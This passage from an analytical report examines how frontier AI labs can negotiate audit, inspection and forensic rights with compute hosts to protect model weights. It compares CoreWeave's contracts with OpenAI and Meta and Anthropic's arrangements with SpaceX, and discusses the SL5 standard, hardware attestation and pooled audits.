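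With a bank's audit clause, the lab would now send an auditor. Under OpenAI's agreement it could send a tester, who might find that the controllers still accept former employees' accounts. That would be strong evidence of a problem, and CoreWeave would probably have to take it seriously. But the tester would need CoreWeave's logs to find out who logged in on 1 October. The filed terms are therefore better than the weak clause but worse than the strong one, under which the lab got those logs on the second day.

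### Meta's earlier agreement

Meta signed a *Master Services Agreement* with CoreWeave in December 2023, seventeen months before OpenAI signed its own. CoreWeave filed Meta's agreement in 2025. It covers CoreWeave's cloud services generally and gives Meta less freedom to examine them than OpenAI has under its agreement.

The body of Meta's contract with CoreWeave, as filed, gives Meta no right to test CoreWeave's systems. Without CoreWeave's written approval, Meta may not reverse engineer the services' source code or use the services in a way that compromises their integrity. These restrictions add to the acceptable use policy. Meta's security engineers would need permission for tests that OpenAI's could apparently start without it.

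Meta has a stronger remedy than OpenAI if CoreWeave won't answer questions. Under section 5(b), Meta can limit, suspend or end CoreWeave's access to Meta's data if CoreWeave doesn't reasonably cooperate with requests for information about its security practices, or if Meta reasonably decides that CoreWeave has violated the agreement. OpenAI's filed terms entitle it to some information but don't set a specific penalty for refusing to provide it.

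The penalty is of limited use because Meta's data is on CoreWeave's computers. Meta could cancel CoreWeave employees' logins to its own software, but to cut off the people who run the hardware, it would have to remove the data and stop using the servers. Both agreements also bar the customer from withholding payment, so Meta couldn't hold back fees while it waited for answers. That rules out one of the small penalties that would help a lab enforce an audit right without ending the contract.

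CoreWeave promised Meta that it would not "materially decrease the security of the Service". If it breaks this promise, Meta's only remedies are to end the agreement and get back what it prepaid. To prove that security had got worse, Meta would need to know how good it was at the start, which is a reason to inspect a site before moving in.

Meta got the better terms on subcontractors. CoreWeave needs Meta's approval before subcontracting any part of the service, and every subcontractor must expressly accept the applicable duties that CoreWeave owes Meta. If Meta's security exhibit contains an audit right, this flow-down clause should extend it to subcontractors, though a landlord could still argue that it isn't a subcontractor.

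That exhibit, Exhibit A, is also missing from the filing. In Meta's agreement the body prevails over the exhibits, the reverse of the order in OpenAI's. This shouldn't matter for a right to audit, because a body that doesn't mention audits doesn't conflict with an exhibit that allows them.

| | OpenAI, May 2025 | Meta, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing CoreWeave's systems | A right, with the results going to CoreWeave | No such right in the filed body |
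| Reverse engineering | Banned, except for agreed development work | Banned without written approval |
| Extra features | CoreWeave must provide them unless impracticable, at cost plus margin | CoreWeave may choose to provide them for a fee |
| Security questions | Information about standards on request | Meta may cut off access to its data if CoreWeave doesn't cooperate |
| Subcontractors | Approval for important work, except by affiliates | Approval for all work, with duties passed on |
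| Withholding fees | Banned | Banned |
| Separate audit clause in the filed body | None | None |
| Security exhibit | Not filed | Not filed |

Two contracts are too few to show that AI developers' terms improved between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI was renting bare metal, where a failed test is less likely to harm other customers, while Meta was buying a wider range of services. Each company also got a term the other didn't.

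### Who has to prove what after a theft

A customer that can't inspect its provider may later have to prove what the provider did wrong. Under its agreement with OpenAI, CoreWeave must cover third parties' claims over a security incident to the extent that CoreWeave's breach of its security standards caused the incident. If a thief stole users' chats and the users sued OpenAI, the two companies might have to work out which standard CoreWeave had broken, and CoreWeave would hold most of the records.

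CoreWeave's March 2025 registration filing includes an indemnity clause from a contract with another customer, which it doesn't name. The clause covers third-party claims over any security incident, except to the extent that the customer caused it, so the customer doesn't have to identify the specific security failure. A lab that fails to get an audit right should ask for this wording, which also gives the provider a financial reason to find its own faults. The indemnity in the filed body of Meta's agreement covers infringement of third-party rights but doesn't mention security incidents.

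None of these clauses would cover a lab's main loss if someone stole its weights, because they cover third-party claims and the lab would bear that loss itself. OpenAI would have to bring its own claim against CoreWeave. Their agreement caps CoreWeave's liability for breaching the security standards, but not for breaching its duty of confidentiality. OpenAI would therefore argue that the theft was a breach of confidentiality, CoreWeave would argue that it was a security failure, and the outcome might depend on how the thief got in. Meta can't make OpenAI's argument, because under its agreement with CoreWeave a breach of the security section is not a breach of confidentiality.

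### Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX

SpaceX, Anthropic's host at Colossus 1, is also a rival because it develops the Grok models. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers. A new tenant would want to know whether any of those connections, or the administrator accounts that went with them, still worked. Nothing public suggests that they did, but it would take an inspection to check.

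In June 2026, SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for about 325,000 Nvidia chips at Colossus and its sister site, Colossus II. After the first three months, either company could end the deal on 90 days' notice. Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term. Cape Fear Advisors compared these terms with those in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which Anthropic filed on 26 October for its share sale. By then the agreed price had risen to about $3.1 billion a month, to apply once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion in total.

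Either side could still leave on 90 days' notice, but not as soon as before. The companies can give notice from January 2027 under one agreement and from March under the other. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the earliest departures in early April and at the end of May. If Anthropic had found a serious security problem at the start of December, it could have moved its weights off the servers at once, but it would still have been committed to the first agreement for about four months. At full price, 90 days of both agreements cost about $9.3 billion.

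Outsiders know little about the agreements partly because SpaceX did not file them. On 29 May, SEC staff asked whether it had considered filing them. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX replied that these were ordinary business contracts and that it didn't depend on them. It added that either side could leave on 90 days' notice, and that it could easily rent the chips to someone else because computing power was scarce. SpaceX's filings therefore give the price and the exit terms, but not the contracts themselves, which would show any rules on who may enter the machine halls or log in to the controllers.

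SpaceX's answer also bears on Anthropic's bargaining power, because a host that can quickly find another tenant has less reason to admit the current one's auditors. But a single customer, which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, about $5 billion. SpaceX might find new tenants for the chips, but it would surely prefer not to replace a third of its revenue in 90 days. Anthropic probably has enough leverage to get some inspection rights, and it may already have them.

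SpaceX and Anthropic are competitors, so each has reason to be wary of the other's access. SpaceX could reasonably object to Anthropic's engineers studying how it builds and runs a cluster. Anthropic has more at stake, because SpaceX's technicians may have physical access to machines that hold Anthropic's model weights. An independent auditor could reassure both companies, as long as Anthropic could tell the auditor what to look for.

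### Anthropic's other hosts

SpaceX is one of many suppliers to Anthropic, which plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Outsiders can't always tell who the suppliers are. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counted 18 relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, and found only four that both sides named in their 2026 filings: those with Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, which named Anthropic in its filings but does not appear in Anthropic's prospectus.

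Some of these companies have several roles. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), which covers the 33 documents filed with the registration statement, reports that Amazon both supplies Anthropic with computing power and owns a stake in it, capped at 12%. It also reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and that Broadcom's $42 billion of notes pay the rent on Anthropic's chips, with interest that accumulates instead of falling due in cash. A host that has invested in a developer loses money if someone steals the developer's weights, so it has a reason to protect them that other hosts lack. But it also has more ways to put pressure on a developer that asks awkward questions.

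The timing of the deals also affects Anthropic's bargaining position. It expected to spend $5 billion in one quarter on short-term computing power, which it buys when demand outruns its long-term supply. A lab that needs chips within weeks has little time to negotiate an audit clause. A further $213.8 billion of commitments depend on the supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or include a right to terminate. According to Cape Fear Advisors, only $4.3 billion of this falls before October 2027. SpaceX could therefore give notice before much of the replacement capacity exists, so Anthropic may have little leverage over SpaceX in early 2027. It should have more with suppliers that still need its commitment to finance a building.

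## What a frontier lab can realistically obtain

A frontier lab that rents a cluster mostly needs records. If three servers restart overnight, the lab needs to find out within a day or two who logged in to their management controllers, who entered the data hall and which technicians opened which servers. It also needs permission to copy a suspect server's firmware, and to run penetration tests on the provider's systems before it loads any model weights. Banks get much of this because their regulators require it. A lab has to negotiate for it, with its own safety commitments as the nearest substitute for a regulatory requirement.

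### What safety commitments ask of hosts

Many of these commitments refer to the security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. The levels run from SL1, which stops amateurs, to SL5, which could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and approaching SL3, which is designed to stop criminal gangs and insiders.

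The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, has since turned the highest level into a draft standard. Its rules, which Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026, require anyone entering a room that holds weights to have the highest of five clearances or an escort who does, and two authorised people must be there at all times. In a hosted cluster, this would apply to the host's technicians. The standard also requires labs to inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, and to pass their security terms down to their suppliers' suppliers. No published compute contract has terms close to these. But security chiefs from OpenAI and the neocloud Fluidstack contributed to the standard, so at least one host knows what labs may ask for.

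Labs themselves promise much less. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly at SL4 across the industry once models can replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, but Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting this standard alone. One officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy and could insist on an audit clause during that review. The policy also provides for outside reviewers to read Anthropic's risk reports and ask questions, but not to visit data centers.

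Anthropic's more detailed plans, from October 2024, include outside penetration testers who imitate malicious insiders and regular audits of its cloud environments (Anthropic, 2026). Those audits look for mistakes in how Anthropic sets up its cloud, so they probably do not extend to the cloud provider's own systems. In August 2025, Anthropic reported "inspection and control measures" over its third-party supply chain but did not say whether anyone visits the companies that host its systems (Anthropic, 2025).

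The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists regular outside audits of the company's security controls. An auditor could review how OpenAI chooses its hosting providers without visiting their sites.

The security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to requiring site inspections. Developers that sign it agree to let only necessary staff into data centers that hold their weights, and to have those sites regularly inspected for unauthorised people and devices. The code does not specify who must inspect them, so a lab might try to rely on a statement from the host's own guards.

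A host's lawyers will take all of this less seriously than a bank's legal duty, because a lab can rewrite its own policy. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Citing an outside standard would strengthen a lab's position and give the contract something more exact than "industry-standard security". Several such standards are in development. The agenda for a July workshop from NIST (2026) included an SL3 standard from RAND, which would suit an ordinary commercial host better than SL5. NIST also took comments until September on the draft by Guo and Tomlinson. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's note on that draft, suggests that it may influence federal purchasing and wider commercial practice.

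### Whether a host's executives count as insiders

A lab also has to decide whether to defend its weights against the people who run its host. This question led to a public dispute about Anthropic in late 2025. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised strong protection against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams, for models that needed its ASL-3 safeguards. It first applied these safeguards to Claude Opus 4, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The promise excluded "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

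Oliver Habryka, in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, argued that the security promise in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had to cover espionage teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, because the policy made no exception for them. Anthropic's weights were on machines in many of these companies' ordinary data centers, where a team with a senior executive's backing could reach them and alter the entry records. Habryka doubted that Anthropic had access to the cameras or to logs that the host couldn't change, and thought a competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights. Habryka estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. The main complaint was that Anthropic wasn't doing what it had promised.

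Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections without exception in every environment where it deployed models, including clouds, but he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, answered that the policy excluded this threat because such people counted as insiders, and doubted that executives would approve a theft. Another commenter defended the hosts' technology. AWS builds its servers so that no employee can log in and read customer data, and the security firm NCC Group had found no gaps that undermined this claim. Habryka responded that someone with unlimited access to the hardware could attack it without logging in.

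The two sides also disagreed about how many people the exclusion covered. Habryka thought Anthropic's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, when most readers would have expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky didn't believe that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights. He then acknowledged that he had understood "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with that authorisation, and that he didn't know why the policy's definition was broader.

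Habryka has the better reading of the text. In its record of the change, Anthropic justifies the exclusion by citing the small number of "employees who might be capable of model theft", which sounds like a description of its own staff. It is harder to judge whether Anthropic was actually exposed, because the evidence is in contracts and security arrangements that it can't publish. The current policy leaves unclear whether a host's staff count as insiders, but it suggests that developers bound by a credible common safety regime needn't treat each other as threats to their weights. A lab whose host is a rival should be slow to accept that, since such a regime might control what the rival did with stolen weights without making them any harder to steal.

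The dispute also exposes a weakness in inspection rights. An auditor who asks for last month's door records sees only what the host has kept, which a dishonest executive could have altered. A lab worried about its host's leadership should have the host send it copies of the records as it creates them. Anyone who wanted to hide a visit would then have to falsify the record before it was sent, or explain later why the host's copy differs from the lab's.

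### Whether audits of labs reach their hosts

Some labs will soon have to undergo audits themselves. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large AI developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Developers must also publish a safety framework that covers cybersecurity, and the law sets rules on access for the audits (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

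If a lab promises in its framework to protect its weights everywhere, the auditor can hardly check that promise without asking about rented clusters. But the law imposes its duties on developers, so an auditor hired by the lab would probably have no right to enter a host's building. If the host refused entry, the auditor might have to rely on the host's SOC 2 report. Many compute contracts that labs sign now will still be running in 2028, so they should already require the host to answer the auditor's questions and allow visits.

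The White House accord is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Its signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose representatives recently met the administration's AI task force (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They have until 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors, but the dates for control standards and board reviews fall the following January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The companies may therefore choose their auditors before they know what the auditors will have to check.

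Google and SpaceX develop AI and also host other labs, so their auditors will work inside companies that hold those labs' weights. If the January standards covered tenants' clusters, Anthropic might learn something about Colossus 1 from an auditor that SpaceX pays. That coverage seems unlikely unless someone asks for it, because the auditors' stated job is to monitor model safety. Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave are not among the six signatories, so the accord would reach their data centers only through their tenants.

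Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warned of a "giant loophole" in the accord and asked who audits the auditors. Desai's company sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the question is fair, because a lab could meet the deadline with an auditor that never asks about hosts.

### What gives a lab bargaining power

Being a site's only tenant probably helps a lab more than having a large contract, because it removes most of the host's objections about other customers. The remaining objections are mostly about cost or inconvenience, and a lab can pay the host to cover those.

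A large contract still gives a lab leverage, most of all before signing, when the host may need the contract to finance the building. Some requests, such as a separate badge system or shielded racks, also become impractical once construction has started. A lab that didn't secure the terms it wanted may get another chance when the host wants it to expand or extend the contract.

A host that owns shares in the lab has a financial reason to accept checks, but it may also want the weights for itself. The Information reported that Microsoft had access to the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4, while Google and Amazon had no such access to Anthropic's, although both were its investors and hosts. Anthropic's terms show that a lab can take a host's money without giving it the weights, but someone at the host might still be able to take them despite the contract.

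A lab has less leverage when computing power is scarce, because the host can easily find another tenant. A lab in a hurry should ask for terms, such as a duty to preserve evidence, that require nothing of the host unless something goes wrong. It can negotiate routine visits when it has more time.

A host that competes with the lab is the hardest case, because it has more use for stolen weights than an ordinary company would. If it refuses even an independent auditor, the lab should consider using that site only for models whose theft the lab could tolerate.

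### Rights under each hosting arrangement

The table estimates which rights and controls a large lab could get to protect its weights. "Documented" means a published contract, policy or official guideline shows that a comparable customer has it. "Plausible" means there is no public example, but the host's usual objections are weak. The tenant boundary is the line between the systems the lab controls and those the host or landlord controls.

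| Right | Shared hyperscaler region | Dedicated hyperscaler cluster | Neocloud bare metal | Leased building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance reports | Documented: standard offer | Documented: standard offer | Documented: OpenAI can request security information | Plausible: would cover only the landlord's part |
| Routine site visit | Unlikely: too many customers | Plausible: one tenant per cluster | Plausible: few customers to admit | Documented: the lab secures its own halls |
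| Inspection on suspicion | Unlikely: logs mix customers | Plausible: easier to separate the logs | Plausible: OpenAI gets cooperation after an incident | Documented inside its halls, plausible outside |
| Tests above the boundary | Documented: public policies | Documented: public policies | Documented: OpenAI's contract | Documented: the lab's own servers |
| Tests below the boundary | Unlikely: a crash could hurt others | Plausible: before weights arrive | Documented: OpenAI's contract | Plausible: needs the landlord's consent |
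| Forensic access after an incident | Unlikely: beyond the lab's own logs | Plausible: through an outside auditor | Plausible: OpenAI's host must preserve evidence | Documented for its servers, plausible for the landlord's cameras |
| Flow-down | Unlikely: same suppliers for everyone | Plausible: for one site's guards | Documented: Meta's contract, perhaps not landlords | Plausible: if agreed before the lease |

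The neocloud column looks strong partly because CoreWeave had to file its contracts publicly. Amazon and Microsoft may have given a large lab equally good terms on a dedicated cluster in contracts that aren't public. A small lab may not be able to get the terms OpenAI got.

A lab in a shared region may still get an inspection under the GDPR, but only of how the provider protects personal data such as users' chats. The lab should therefore keep its most valuable models out of shared regions if it can.

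Leasing a building gives the lab the most control, but it also makes the lab responsible for checking much of its own operation. The lab employs or contracts the technicians who open the servers, and has to check that someone cancels their badges when they leave. The landlord may still control the outer doors and the cooling, so the lease needs to give the lab access to the records for both.

### A package for a sole-tenant cluster

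Suppose a neocloud is preparing a site for one lab, in a building it rents from a landlord. The site has 50,000 accelerators in 6,250 servers, and the lab will pay $2 billion a year (these figures are invented). The lab could ask for the following terms and offer something in return for each.

| When | What the lab gets | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Before signing | Written consent from the landlord and guard company, and a list of every subcontractor | An outside auditor, so the lab's engineers don't see the host's designs |
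| Before loading weights | Ten days to attack the management network, controllers and firmware | Rent during the tests, and no attacks on the host's other sites |
| Every day | Copies of controller logins, door entries and repair tickets | No requests for records from other sites without a specific suspicion |
| Every quarter | Four inspectors on site for five days | Two weeks' notice and payment for the host's time |
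| On reasonable suspicion | Evidence preserved at once, logs within 24 hours, an auditor on site within 48 | Payment if the auditor finds no breach |
| If the host refuses | A credit against the next bill, then a right to leave without penalty | A quick decision by an independent expert on whether the request was fair |

Both of CoreWeave's published contracts bar the customer from withholding payment, and the credit is a way around that term. A host that depends on steady income to repay its loans may prefer giving a small, capped credit to having a customer stop paying.

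Four inspectors working for five days, four times a year, is 80 days of work. At $2,500 a day, that comes to $200,000 a year, or 0.01% of the rent. Ten days of tests before loading would cost much more, about $55 million, because the lab pays about $5.5 million a day for chips it isn't using.

The lab can cut the cost of idle time by testing the site in stages. If the host delivers the cluster in ten equal batches, the testers could spend ten days on the first and one day on each of the others, and the idle time would cost about $10 million. Most of the weaknesses in the management network would show up in the first batch, and the one-day checks could find controllers that technicians had left open in later batches.

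Quarterly inspections can still miss tampering that affects only a few servers. If someone has altered 1% of the servers, an inspector who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The chance is less than 5% if someone has altered a single server, which may be all an intruder needs to steal the weights.

The daily records make the inspection much more useful. If the tickets show that technicians opened 40 servers that quarter, the inspectors can check all 40. The lab can also compare the tickets with its own logs and add to the inspection list any server that went offline with no matching ticket. Random checks would still be worthwhile, because a careful technician might alter a server during an ordinary repair and leave records that look normal.

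If the lab has to give something up, it should first accept fewer routine visits. It should hold out longest for the daily records and the duty to preserve evidence, because no later inspection can recover a log that the host has deleted. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave already gives OpenAI the right to test and requires CoreWeave to preserve evidence after an incident, which makes those requests easier to defend. No published contract gives a lab its host's door records every day. The host may object that the records contain personal data about its staff, but it could replace the names with numbers and identify people only when the lab has a reason to ask.

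### What hardware attestation can replace

Some of these checks don't need a visit. In attestation, a chip proves to the lab what is running on a machine. As the machine starts, the chip records a digital fingerprint of each piece of firmware and software. It signs the list of fingerprints with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it, then sends the signed list to the lab. The lab only releases the key that decrypts the weights if the fingerprints match those of versions it has approved.

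Attestation checks the software it covers better than an inspector can. The quarterly team might check 300 servers, while attestation can check all 6,250 every time they start. Confidential computing also makes a stolen administrator login less dangerous. If the three servers in the October example had used both, the lab would have known within minutes whether they had restarted with approved software, though not who had restarted them.

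The chip's attestation covers only what the chip measures, which may not include the management controller or the network card. It doesn't show who is standing next to the rack or whether a former technician's badge still works. The lab therefore still needs the cameras and door records, especially since vendors don't claim that commercial chips withstand physical attacks.

The protection also has weak points. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depend on a protected area in the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify code, so a flaw in that processor could expose the accelerator too. Their standard calls for accelerators that can lock out the server on their own, but chipmakers need years to design this, so labs have to request it long before they buy. The standard also calls for labs to test a sample of accelerators on delivery, to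 confirm that the isolation works and that the chips reject unsigned code. Someone therefore has to inspect the hardware before the lab can rely on its attestation.

The same standard proposes a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold weights. If the limit were one megabyte per second, an intruder would need about 23 days to send a two-terabyte model out over the network. That would give the lab time to notice, even if the intruder had full control of the software. An inspector would still have to confirm that nobody had run a cable around the device that enforces the limit or carried out a disk.

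A lab can also place fake model weights on its rented servers without asking the host. These set off an alarm when someone opens them, and Anthropic's 2024 plans include them. They might catch a curious administrator, but not someone who reads the real weights directly from memory.

### A pooled audit by labs

Several labs rent from the same hosts. CoreWeave has contracts with OpenAI and Meta, and reportedly with Anthropic, so the three could audit it together, as European banks do with the hyperscalers. The best reasons to pool are that auditors who understand AI clusters are scarce and that the labs would put more pressure on the host together. Pooling would also reduce each lab's share of the work from 400 auditor days to about 199, using the invented figures given earlier for banks, but this matters less because labs can easily afford the extra days.

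The banks' group lets every member see all the evidence, which wouldn't suit labs because a lab might use a host's records to guess when a rival's next model is due. The labs should therefore hire an independent auditor, as the German insurers did. The auditor would tell all the labs about faults in shared systems, but tell each lab privately about its own servers. If a host also develops AI models, as Google does, its model developers should see none of this information.

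Pooled audits also raise competition-law problems. Labs could be accused of colluding if they exchanged prices or expansion plans during an audit, or agreed to boycott a host until it fixed a fault. A shared list of security questions is much safer. The labs should keep prices and capacity out of the discussion, have a lawyer attend the meetings, and decide separately whether to keep renting. They could also ask the competition authorities for guidance before they start. Financial rules expressly accept pooled audits by banks, but labs have no equivalent.

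A pool would be most useful for the systems a host uses to manage all its sites, such as its administrators' central login. Every tenant depends on that login, and the auditor could test how the host protects it without learning much about any one lab's plans. A pool would add little at a site with one tenant.
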